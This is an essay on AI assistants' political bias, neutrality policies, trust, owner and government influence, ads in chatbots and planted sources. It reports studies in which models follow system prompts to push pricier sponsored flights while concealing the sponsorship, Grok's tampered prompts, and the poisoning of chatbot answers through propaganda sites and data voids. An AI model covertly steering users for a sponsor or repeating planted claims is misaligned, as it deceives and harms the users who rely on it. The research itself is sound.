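In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test of whether newer models answered hot-button questions with only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, which powered ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. *AI politically biased*, Jewish World Review's reprint of the *Post* article, adds that GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments just once.

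The results depended heavily on the instructions. The *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and removed the restrictions in stages. The last stage also dropped questions on which few Republicans take the supposedly right-leaning side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

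| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words leave little room for two sides, and the word "essay" may have prompted the models to argue for one, so the *Post*'s figures are a poor guide to what users see. But they don't show that the models are neutral either. When the LessWrong writer used AI models to check the last set of answers for subtler preferences, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Yet 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers had presented both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a model that always mentions both sides and always recommends the left-wing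 policy, which would get a perfect score under the *Post*'s method.

At least one developer already uses the *Post*'s test in its marketing. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) calls Palmyra x6 the most even-handed model in the developer's comparison because it presents both sides on 80% of the questions. A company could raise that number by adding one sentence from the other side to every answer.

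Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, looked for a subtler kind of bias by comparing answers on 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as socialism and capitalism. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a ten-point indictment. When they made the same request about Islam, it refused to write "a blanket attack" on any religion and offered to criticise specific practices instead. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself, so a user who saw only one would probably not notice a double standard.

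Phan and colleagues scored each model on whether its rhetoric was equally warm or harsh towards both sides, and on how helpful its answers were. A model needs to do well on both, because it could balance its rhetoric by hedging everything, or be helpful by writing propaganda for whoever asks. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for balanced rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%. Gemini had almost none of the large lead it had in the *Post*'s test. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, the models' rhetoric became more balanced, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

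Then they trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding answers that were helpful and fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than any of the leading models they tested. However, GPT-5.5 did the scoring, and an AI model wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples. The method also assumes that the paired topics deserve matching treatment. If one politician in a pair has taken bribes and the other hasn't, treating them alike would be false balance.

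Most of these tests concern American politics, but *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in the pair in 22.3% and 14.2% of cases, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Refusing only one side is partisan, even if the refusal looks cautious on its own.

Broader tests reveal less about political slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how many of the answers were politically unfair.

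### What the developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. They include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, according to a list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. No topic is off limits unless it breaks a safety rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions can override, so an assistant shouldn't drift towards a user's politics because of the tone of the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

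Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its opinions but blunt about facts. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect society. But the constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Anthropic's 2025 post on political bias reconciles these aims by asking Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus" and to be accurate on any topic.

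Both companies therefore reject a general rule of giving each side equal space. Their assistants should say that humans are the main cause of global warming, but on the death penalty they should explain the arguments and let the user decide.

Businesses that build products on these models can turn off their political balance. Anthropic gives the example of a debate-practice service, which needs one-sided speeches. That exception is sensible, but someone using another company's app may not know what instructions that company has given the model. OpenAI's promise about hidden instructions covers only its own products.

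The rules also leave much to the companies' judgement. A reviewer in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to suggest that an assistant can supply "important context" without controversy, since people disagree about which context is important. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives will in effect decide a model's politics until researchers have better ways to measure them.

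### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and the political centre is a position like any other. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be sure what the assistant's makers intended. There are also technical obstacles, since people with opinions write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average may still give one user a slanted answer.

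Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and argue that developers can still approximate it. They describe eight ways to do so. For a single answer, an assistant can refuse, sidestep the question with related information, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Across all answers, a company can have the assistant treat every user and topic alike, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish the assistant's leanings. People could also choose from many assistants with different leanings.

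Refusing to answer political questions is safe and easy to understand, but useless to a voter who wanted an answer. Presenting all reasonable views is far more informative, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. A market of partisan assistants would resemble the nineteenth-century party press. Users would need to know each assistant's politics, and so far most models lean the same way.

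Mirroring the user hardly deserves to count as neutrality. It gives people more of what they already believe, much as a sycophantic assistant does.

Fisher and colleagues argue persuasively that perfect political neutrality is impossible, but checking whether an assistant treats the two sides alike is easier than they suggest. In an afternoon, researchers can have an assistant write the same story a thousand times with the parties swapped, which nobody could ask of a reporter. They can then compare the results without knowing what the assistant's makers intended.

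### Too much balance, or too little

Critics worry that a company anxious to look fair will create false balance by treating settled questions as open. Fisher and colleagues found signs of this in older models. They wrote 48 questions that they thought an assistant should answer directly, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bans slavery and torture among other things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. The researchers chose the ideal responses themselves, and others might draw the line elsewhere, but there is little reasonable disagreement about whether torture is wrong.

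An assistant that gives equal weight to the two parties' views will also change its answers when a party changes its views. The LessWrong writer points out that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs. When they changed their minds, such an assistant would have become friendlier to tariffs, even if the evidence had stayed the same.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic is adjusting Claude to current political demands in the United States, citing a training instruction to respect "traditional values and institutions". The timing counts against this, since Anthropic says it has trained models on such instructions since early 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. But companies do have a reason to please whoever is in power, and a promise of even-handedness is a convenient way to explain doing so.

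Other critics think that balanced answers hide a bias. The double standard on religion supports this view, as do the GPT-5.5 answers that presented both sides but leaned left. Some of that lean may come from following the evidence. The LessWrong writer and Phan and colleagues both cite research by Suyash Fulay and others, which found that training models to be truthful tended to make them lean left. But following the evidence can't explain why a model would write a harsh critique of one religion and refuse to write one of another.

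Complaints about false balance and double standards call for different remedies. Adding a paragraph from the other side makes false balance worse and does little about a double standard. Testing matched requests catches double standards, and it needn't weaken true statements as long as the matched requests really are alike.

### What perceived fairness can and can't settle

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall suggests that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust the models to make them more broadly trusted. This approach is appealing because trust depends on perception, but it works best when partisans agree on which way an answer leans. If both Democrats and Republicans think an answer about the death penalty favours abolition, the company should probably rewrite it.

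When Democrats and Republicans disagree about an answer's slant, aiming for an average rating of 0 can make the answer worse. Suppose people rate slant from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). An assistant says plainly that humans are the main cause of global warming, and Democrats rate the answer 0 while Republicans rate it −2, for an average of −1. A vaguer answer that gives half its space to doubters gets +1 from Democrats and −1 from Republicans. The average is now 0, but the answer is less accurate and both sides think it is biased.

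Some people will object to balanced answers. In March 2026 the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) asked several chatbots about a dispute involving Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Claude presented both sides, and the group, which thought the answer was obvious, called this "absurd fence-sitting". Claude could have satisfied the group only by agreeing with it, which would have looked like bias to Hegseth's opponents.

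Companies could learn more by asking partisans whether an answer describes their own side well than by asking them whether the whole answer is balanced. Partisans are poor judges of overall balance, but they know what their own side believes. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. To check this, a company could ask opponents of abortion whether an answer states their case well, and ask supporters of abortion rights about theirs. If one group keeps saying no, the assistant is describing that side badly, and the company can fix that without changing any facts.

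## How AI assistants could lose public trust

Two people can expect the same accuracy from an AI assistant and still lose confidence in it at very different speeds. Suppose Maya has checked 100 of an assistant's answers and found 90 of them right, so she expects it to be right 90% of the time. Tom also expects 90%, but he has only a vague impression, worth about as much to him as ten checked answers with nine right. Then each of them catches the assistant in five errors in a row. If they update by dividing the right answers by all the answers, they get

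Maya: 90 / (100 + 5) = 86%

Tom: 9 / (10 + 5) = 60%.

Tom and Maya use the same assistant and have seen the same mistakes, but Tom would lose trust in it more easily. Most users are probably more like Tom, since few Americans find it easy to check information from AI.

Maya and Tom would each need 45 right answers in a row to get back to 90%. But Tom is much more likely than Maya to stop asking before then, because he now expects two in five answers to be wrong.

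Old evidence can lose its value, which the model does not account for. If Maya learns that the company has secretly changed the assistant's instructions, the 100 answers she checked effectively came from a different source. If she now gives them a tenth of their former weight, she is in Tom's position, and five errors would take her to 60% as well. Interference by an owner, an advertiser or a government can damage trust more than ordinary mistakes do, because it also makes past success less reassuring.

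### Is trust lost faster than it is won?

Trust is easier to destroy than to create, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* in 1993. He asked 103 students how different news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust a lot, while most good news raised it only a little. The one event that raised it substantially was giving a board of local people the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic pointed out that an accident is a definite event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation is hard to notice. People who distrust an institution also tend to avoid it, so they miss evidence that might change their minds.

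Some of this asymmetry is arithmetic. If Tom had seen one more right answer before his run of bad luck, his estimate would have risen from 90% to 91%. One wrong answer would have lowered it to 82%, a change nine times as large. When people already expect a source to be right, a right answer raises their trust only a little, while a wrong one lowers it a lot. By the same arithmetic, someone who expects an assistant to be wrong nine times in ten should raise their estimate a lot after a right answer.

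People's existing beliefs seem to influence how bad news affects their trust. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about news on genetically modified food. Overall, bad news had more effect than good news. But people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted the news to fit what they already believed, while bad news had more effect on those in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also reports evidence that established trust can survive bad news about the nuclear power industry and the food supply.

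If the same holds for AI assistants, enthusiasts will excuse a scandal and sceptics will say they expected it. The undecided are the most likely to change their minds, and there are many of them. In AP-NORC's summer poll, far more Americans were somewhat confident in information from AI than very confident.

### How people react when a machine is wrong

A driver who picks a slow route will usually shrug it off, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues use this example to introduce algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make errors. Participants in their experiments showed this reluctance even though, of the 741 who saw both a model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

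This aversion can be reduced, however. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Users of AI assistants can argue with an answer or ask for another, which may give them a similar feeling of control.

Recent experiments with a conversational assistant suggest that people forgive its mistakes far more readily than they forgave those of the statistical models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. The researchers had it argue either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Only some students were told the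 correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students ended up agreeing with the assistant on the fifth question.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

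Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback, trust fell, but 61% of the unsure students still followed an assistant that had just misled them four times, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Students' trust was high before the assistants had earned it, and fell only when students saw proof of errors.

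The results differ from those of the older experiments partly because an assistant can argue. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the answer, an assistant with four known errors convinced 6% of confident students, instead of 21%. They also found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, the opposite of algorithm aversion. The participants were mostly young psychology students, and the model, GPT-4.5, had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary users may be harder to mislead.

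Nobody tells users the correct answer to most everyday questions afterwards, so scattered errors may do little harm to an assistant's reputation. A bigger threat is that a journalist, a court or a regulator reveals many errors at once. Brittle trust can also break after a single error, even one in somebody else's conversation. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) quotes a user who first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey and wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

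### Owners who rewrite the instructions

The owner of an assistant can change what it tells millions of people by editing a few lines of its system prompt. The best-known examples come from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval.

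On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. One was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement carried by Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that someone had bypassed its review process, and promised new checks. The Decoder reported that xAI also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, but the company didn't say what had happened to whoever made the change.

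Those measures did not prevent a worse failure two months later, in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that it removed the instruction the same day Grok made the posts. Because xAI published Grok's prompts, reporters could find the new instruction quickly. O'Neill recommends this kind of openness, which lets competent outsiders assess what they read. But xAI later put most of the blame on old code that made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to. If that is right, the published prompt explained only part of Grok's behaviour.

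These failures were crude enough to be widely noticed, but smaller edits are harder to see. That same month, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. The *New York Times* then put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, although about a third had moved to the left. A user who didn't compare versions would have had no way to know that the answers had changed, or why.

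In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on people manipulating it with their questions. A few weeks later, it was producing sexualised images of real women and children on request, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. The image scandal wasn't about the accuracy of Grok's answers, but it is hard to credit a company with the honesty and competence O'Neill describes when it repeatedly has to explain such incidents.

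It is less clear that any of this harmed Grok much. Within a week of the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with three competitors. The decision suggests that at least one large customer thought the problem was either fixed or irrelevant, though a defence ministry's view may differ from the general public's.

### Advertising inside the conversation

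Advertising gives a company a reason to bias its assistant's answers, much as being paid by bond issuers gave credit rating agencies a reason to raise their ratings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described ChatGPT's lack of ads as a strength because users "know that the answers they're getting are not influenced by advertisers" (quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*).

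OpenAI changed course in January 2026. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would never influence answers, would be labelled and kept separate, and would not appear near topics such as health or politics. Ads began in the United States on 9 February for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with ads at 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts it at 83.

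In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it gave neither the questions it asked nor the results. The update came less than seven weeks after the ads launched, when few people outside the United States had seen one. Anthropic is betting that people do mind ads. It has promised to keep them out of Claude and said so in Super Bowl commercials.

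The format of the ads has already changed. The first ones appeared below the answers. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people click an ad to chat with a chatbot that a business has paid for (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it tested ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on an answer (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Neither format breaks the promise about answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that the major companies have kept a visible boundary between ads and answers, and warns that paid influence within the answers themselves would be much harder to locate, disclose or audit.

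An experiment with 2,012 e-book readers shows that the boundary matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or an AI assistant. A fifth of the books, selected at random, were "sponsored". The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

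| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the assistant's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

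Placing sponsored books first in a chat had no significant effect compared with search. Telling the assistant to sell them had a large effect, and a label did not reliably reduce it. OpenAI's labelled ads below an answer are closer to sponsored placement than to an assistant told to sell, which is reassuring as long as OpenAI keeps its promise that ads won't influence answers.

Current models would mostly go along if a company broke such a promise. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged but did not strictly order them to favour certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, though in another test Claude failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recommended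 the more expensive flight to 74% of users who seemed well off and 27% of those who seemed poor, so an auditor posing as one kind of customer could badly misjudge what others were seeing. The instructions were written for the experiment and have nothing to do with how ChatGPT's ads work.

Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of this work on 12 models and found that a request of about 30 tokens cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. But people will only make the request if they suspect ads, and many don't. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot, which in some cases worked product placements into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% did not notice any ads. People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible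 and helpful than answers with none, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed the ads. A company that cares only about its ratings would therefore hide them.

In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot were wary of websites that might have paid to appear in its answers, but didn't much mind if Copilot favoured Microsoft's own links. An assistant may therefore meet less resistance when it steers people towards its owner's products than towards an advertiser's.

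Learning about hidden influence can reduce people's trust in AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), nearly 500 people rated an AI's advice before and after finding out that it had manipulated them. Afterwards they were less inclined to rely on it, and their trust in AI in general fell slightly. People who had used an interface that exposed the manipulation also believed less strongly that AI has its users' best interests at heart. A scandal at one company could therefore reduce trust in its competitors somewhat. People's behaviour may change less, though. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who kept their book rather than take a dollar fell by only about five percentage points after the researchers revealed the persuasion.

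### Governments that decide what counts as neutral

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards. The first, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

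The budget office's guidance of December 2025 is milder than the order's title suggests. It requires agencies to ask vendors for items such as a summary of how they trained and tested the model, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. Vendors don't have to hand over a model's parameters. Most of these requirements would be useful whichever party was in power, and the guidance doesn't apply to the assistants the public uses.

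The order could still affect the assistants the public uses, because few companies want to maintain one model for the government and another for everybody else. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within four months of the order, though they may have planned to anyway. A user can't tell whether a company changed an answer because it was unfair or because a large customer disliked it. The order demands neutrality but singles out one side's beliefs, which gives Democrats a reason to suspect that companies are changing answers to please the government. If a later president rewrote the list of dogmas, Republicans would have reason to suspect the same.

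In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The ranking was an opinion, and a good assistant would probably have declined to give it. But a company that changes such answers under legal threat becomes less independent, even if the new answers are better.

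China's government controls content directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to produce nothing that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. This last rule stops companies from passing the test by refusing everything, so users run into fewer obvious gaps.

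Polling doesn't show that such government control ruins trust. In a survey that the public relations firm Edelman published in early 2025, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, and "AI" covers much more than chatbots. Still, users who don't know that an answer has been withheld can't lose trust over it. Government control may reduce trust in an assistant more abroad, where users can compare it with others. When the Chinese assistant DeepSeek became popular in the West in January 2025, some of journalists' first questions to it were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it would not discuss.

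### Planted sources

Outsiders can influence an assistant by publishing material for it to find. A Russian operation called the Pravda network runs well over a hundred websites that republish Kremlin propaganda in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect that the network publishes largely for machines. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. These articles could reach an assistant through its training data or its web searches.

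In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources. Newspapers around the world reported the figure as evidence that Russia had infected Western AI.

A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found a much smaller effect. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers, of which 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. In most of those cases the chatbot called the claims unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly when a question used the propaganda's own narrow terms and reliable outlets had written little about the subject. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage data voids, and think they explain the results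 better than a successful plan to corrupt the models.

The two results differ largely because the studies asked different questions. NewsGuard used only claims that it knew the network was spreading, and asked about each in three ways, one of which imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. This shows how an assistant handles an attack, but exaggerates how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda. The Harvard journal's study is small and covers few topics. In a later test by NPR and NewsGuard, in August 2026, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, which supports the less alarming result.

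Anyone can exploit data voids, which are topics with little published information, to get AI assistants to repeat false claims. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Nobody had written anything to contradict him, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. A seller of dubious supplements could use the same trick, and people who found out might blame the assistant more than the seller.

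### Could assistants split by party?

American news outlets lost the trust of one party's voters long before the other's, and politicians' attacks on the press probably contributed. AI assistants have begun to attract similar attacks. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

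Some users took sides. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often as on the day before. Nobody recorded the political affiliation of the people who switched. Many were presumably Democrats, but others may have objected to surveillance under any president, or just been curious about an app in the news.

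There is little other evidence on which assistant each party's supporters use. Overall use is almost identical in the two parties. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, but in the *Washington Post*'s test it was about as likely as Claude to give only left-leaning arguments. So far the assistants' political images seem to differ more than their answers, so a conservative who switched to Grok for its politics might be disappointed.

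Cost is one reason to doubt that assistants will split along party lines as cable news did. A talk-radio host needs only a studio and a few hundred thousand loyal listeners, but training a leading model costs so much more that its maker can hardly afford to give up half the country. An assistant can also agree with Democrats and Republicans in separate conversations, which no television channel can do. People whose assistant already agrees with them may see no reason to look for a partisan one.

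Partisan AI assistants are fairly cheap to build because they can run on another company's model. In August 2025 Trump's social network, Truth Social, launched a search assistant that uses technology from Perplexity. Reporters who tried it found that it cited mainly conservative outlets such as Fox News, but it still told them that Americans were paying for Trump's tariffs and that the 2020 election had not been stolen. Choosing friendly sources was evidently not enough to control the answers, though a more determined owner could add instructions. Whether partisan assistants spread probably depends on whether party leaders keep telling supporters to avoid mainstream assistants, as Republican leaders did with the press.

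### Why people may keep using assistants they distrust

Many people keep using AI assistants even though they know the assistants make things up. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of users said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Many had instead changed how they used the assistant, relying on it for small things and checking the important ones. The study relied on self-reports, and people who had stopped using assistants were probably less likely to take part.

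ChatGPT also kept growing while OpenAI introduced ads and faced a boycott, whatever effect these had on people's opinion of the company. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users, and by October 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion. ChatGPT is free, answers quickly at any hour, and remembers earlier conversations, which makes switching to a competitor inconvenient.

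O'Neill would take people's use of AI assistants as some evidence of trust, since people have alternatives. But a person can keep using an assistant to tidy up emails long after they have stopped believing what it says about an election, just as some readers distrusted a newspaper's politics but kept buying it for the sport. An assistant could therefore lose its standing as a source of information while its user numbers kept rising. The signs would be changes in what people ask it and how often they check the answers, which almost no one but AI companies can see.

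## The dangers of a widely trusted AI assistant

High public trust in an AI assistant can do harm even if nearly all its answers are right. When many people rely on the same assistant, they all make the same mistakes when it is wrong. They may also get out of the habit of checking its answers, and the newspapers that gathered the facts in those answers may lose paying readers.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

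Suppose a town asks 101 advisers whether an old bridge is safe and goes with the majority. Each adviser is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. So the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each adviser is rather poor. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

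Now suppose all 101 advisers ask the same AI assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and repeat its answer. Each adviser is now far more reliable, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time, five times as often as before. The vote is also unanimous, so no dissenters make the town think again.

Someone acting alone, such as a patient asking about ibuprofen, is better off with a source that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 60% of the time. But people who make decisions together can do worse when even a fairly small number of them follow the same source.

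| Advisers who repeat the assistant's answer | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| All 101 | 90% |

When 30 of the 101 advisers follow the assistant, the other 71 have little effect on the majority's answer. If the assistant is wrong, at least 51 of those 71 must be right for the majority to be right, and on average only about 43 are.

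This assumes that the original advisers' errors were independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake made another's no more likely. Real advisers' errors are often not independent, because engineers learn from the same textbooks, voters read the same newspaper, and everyone asks their friends. Suppose a misleading report fools most of the advisers on one question in five, so that each is right 20% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest. Each adviser is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority now gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, so it is right only about 80% of the time, and the town would do better to follow the assistant.

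How much an AI assistant adds to shared error depends on how many errors people already shared before using it. Readers of the *New York Times* in 1919, for example, mostly shared the same errors about Russia.

Using several assistants may not restore much independence of opinion. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a 2026 study, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, in which Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models edit social media posts on contested topics. The models shifted the views expressed in the posts even when told to preserve the meaning, and different models tended to shift them in similar directions.

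An AI assistant can spread an old error, as one small case shows. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Scientists had made the same mistake, since 19 of the study's 94 citations came after the retraction. But those scientists each made the mistake separately, while a single assistant can repeat it to everyone who asks. This case involves only one answer, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

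### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Shared errors matter more if assistants can change what people believe, and experiments show that they can. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

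In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the people who heard the counter-arguments, 27.4% dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. The effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought evidence could hardly shift such beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy needs such as a sense of control. According to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

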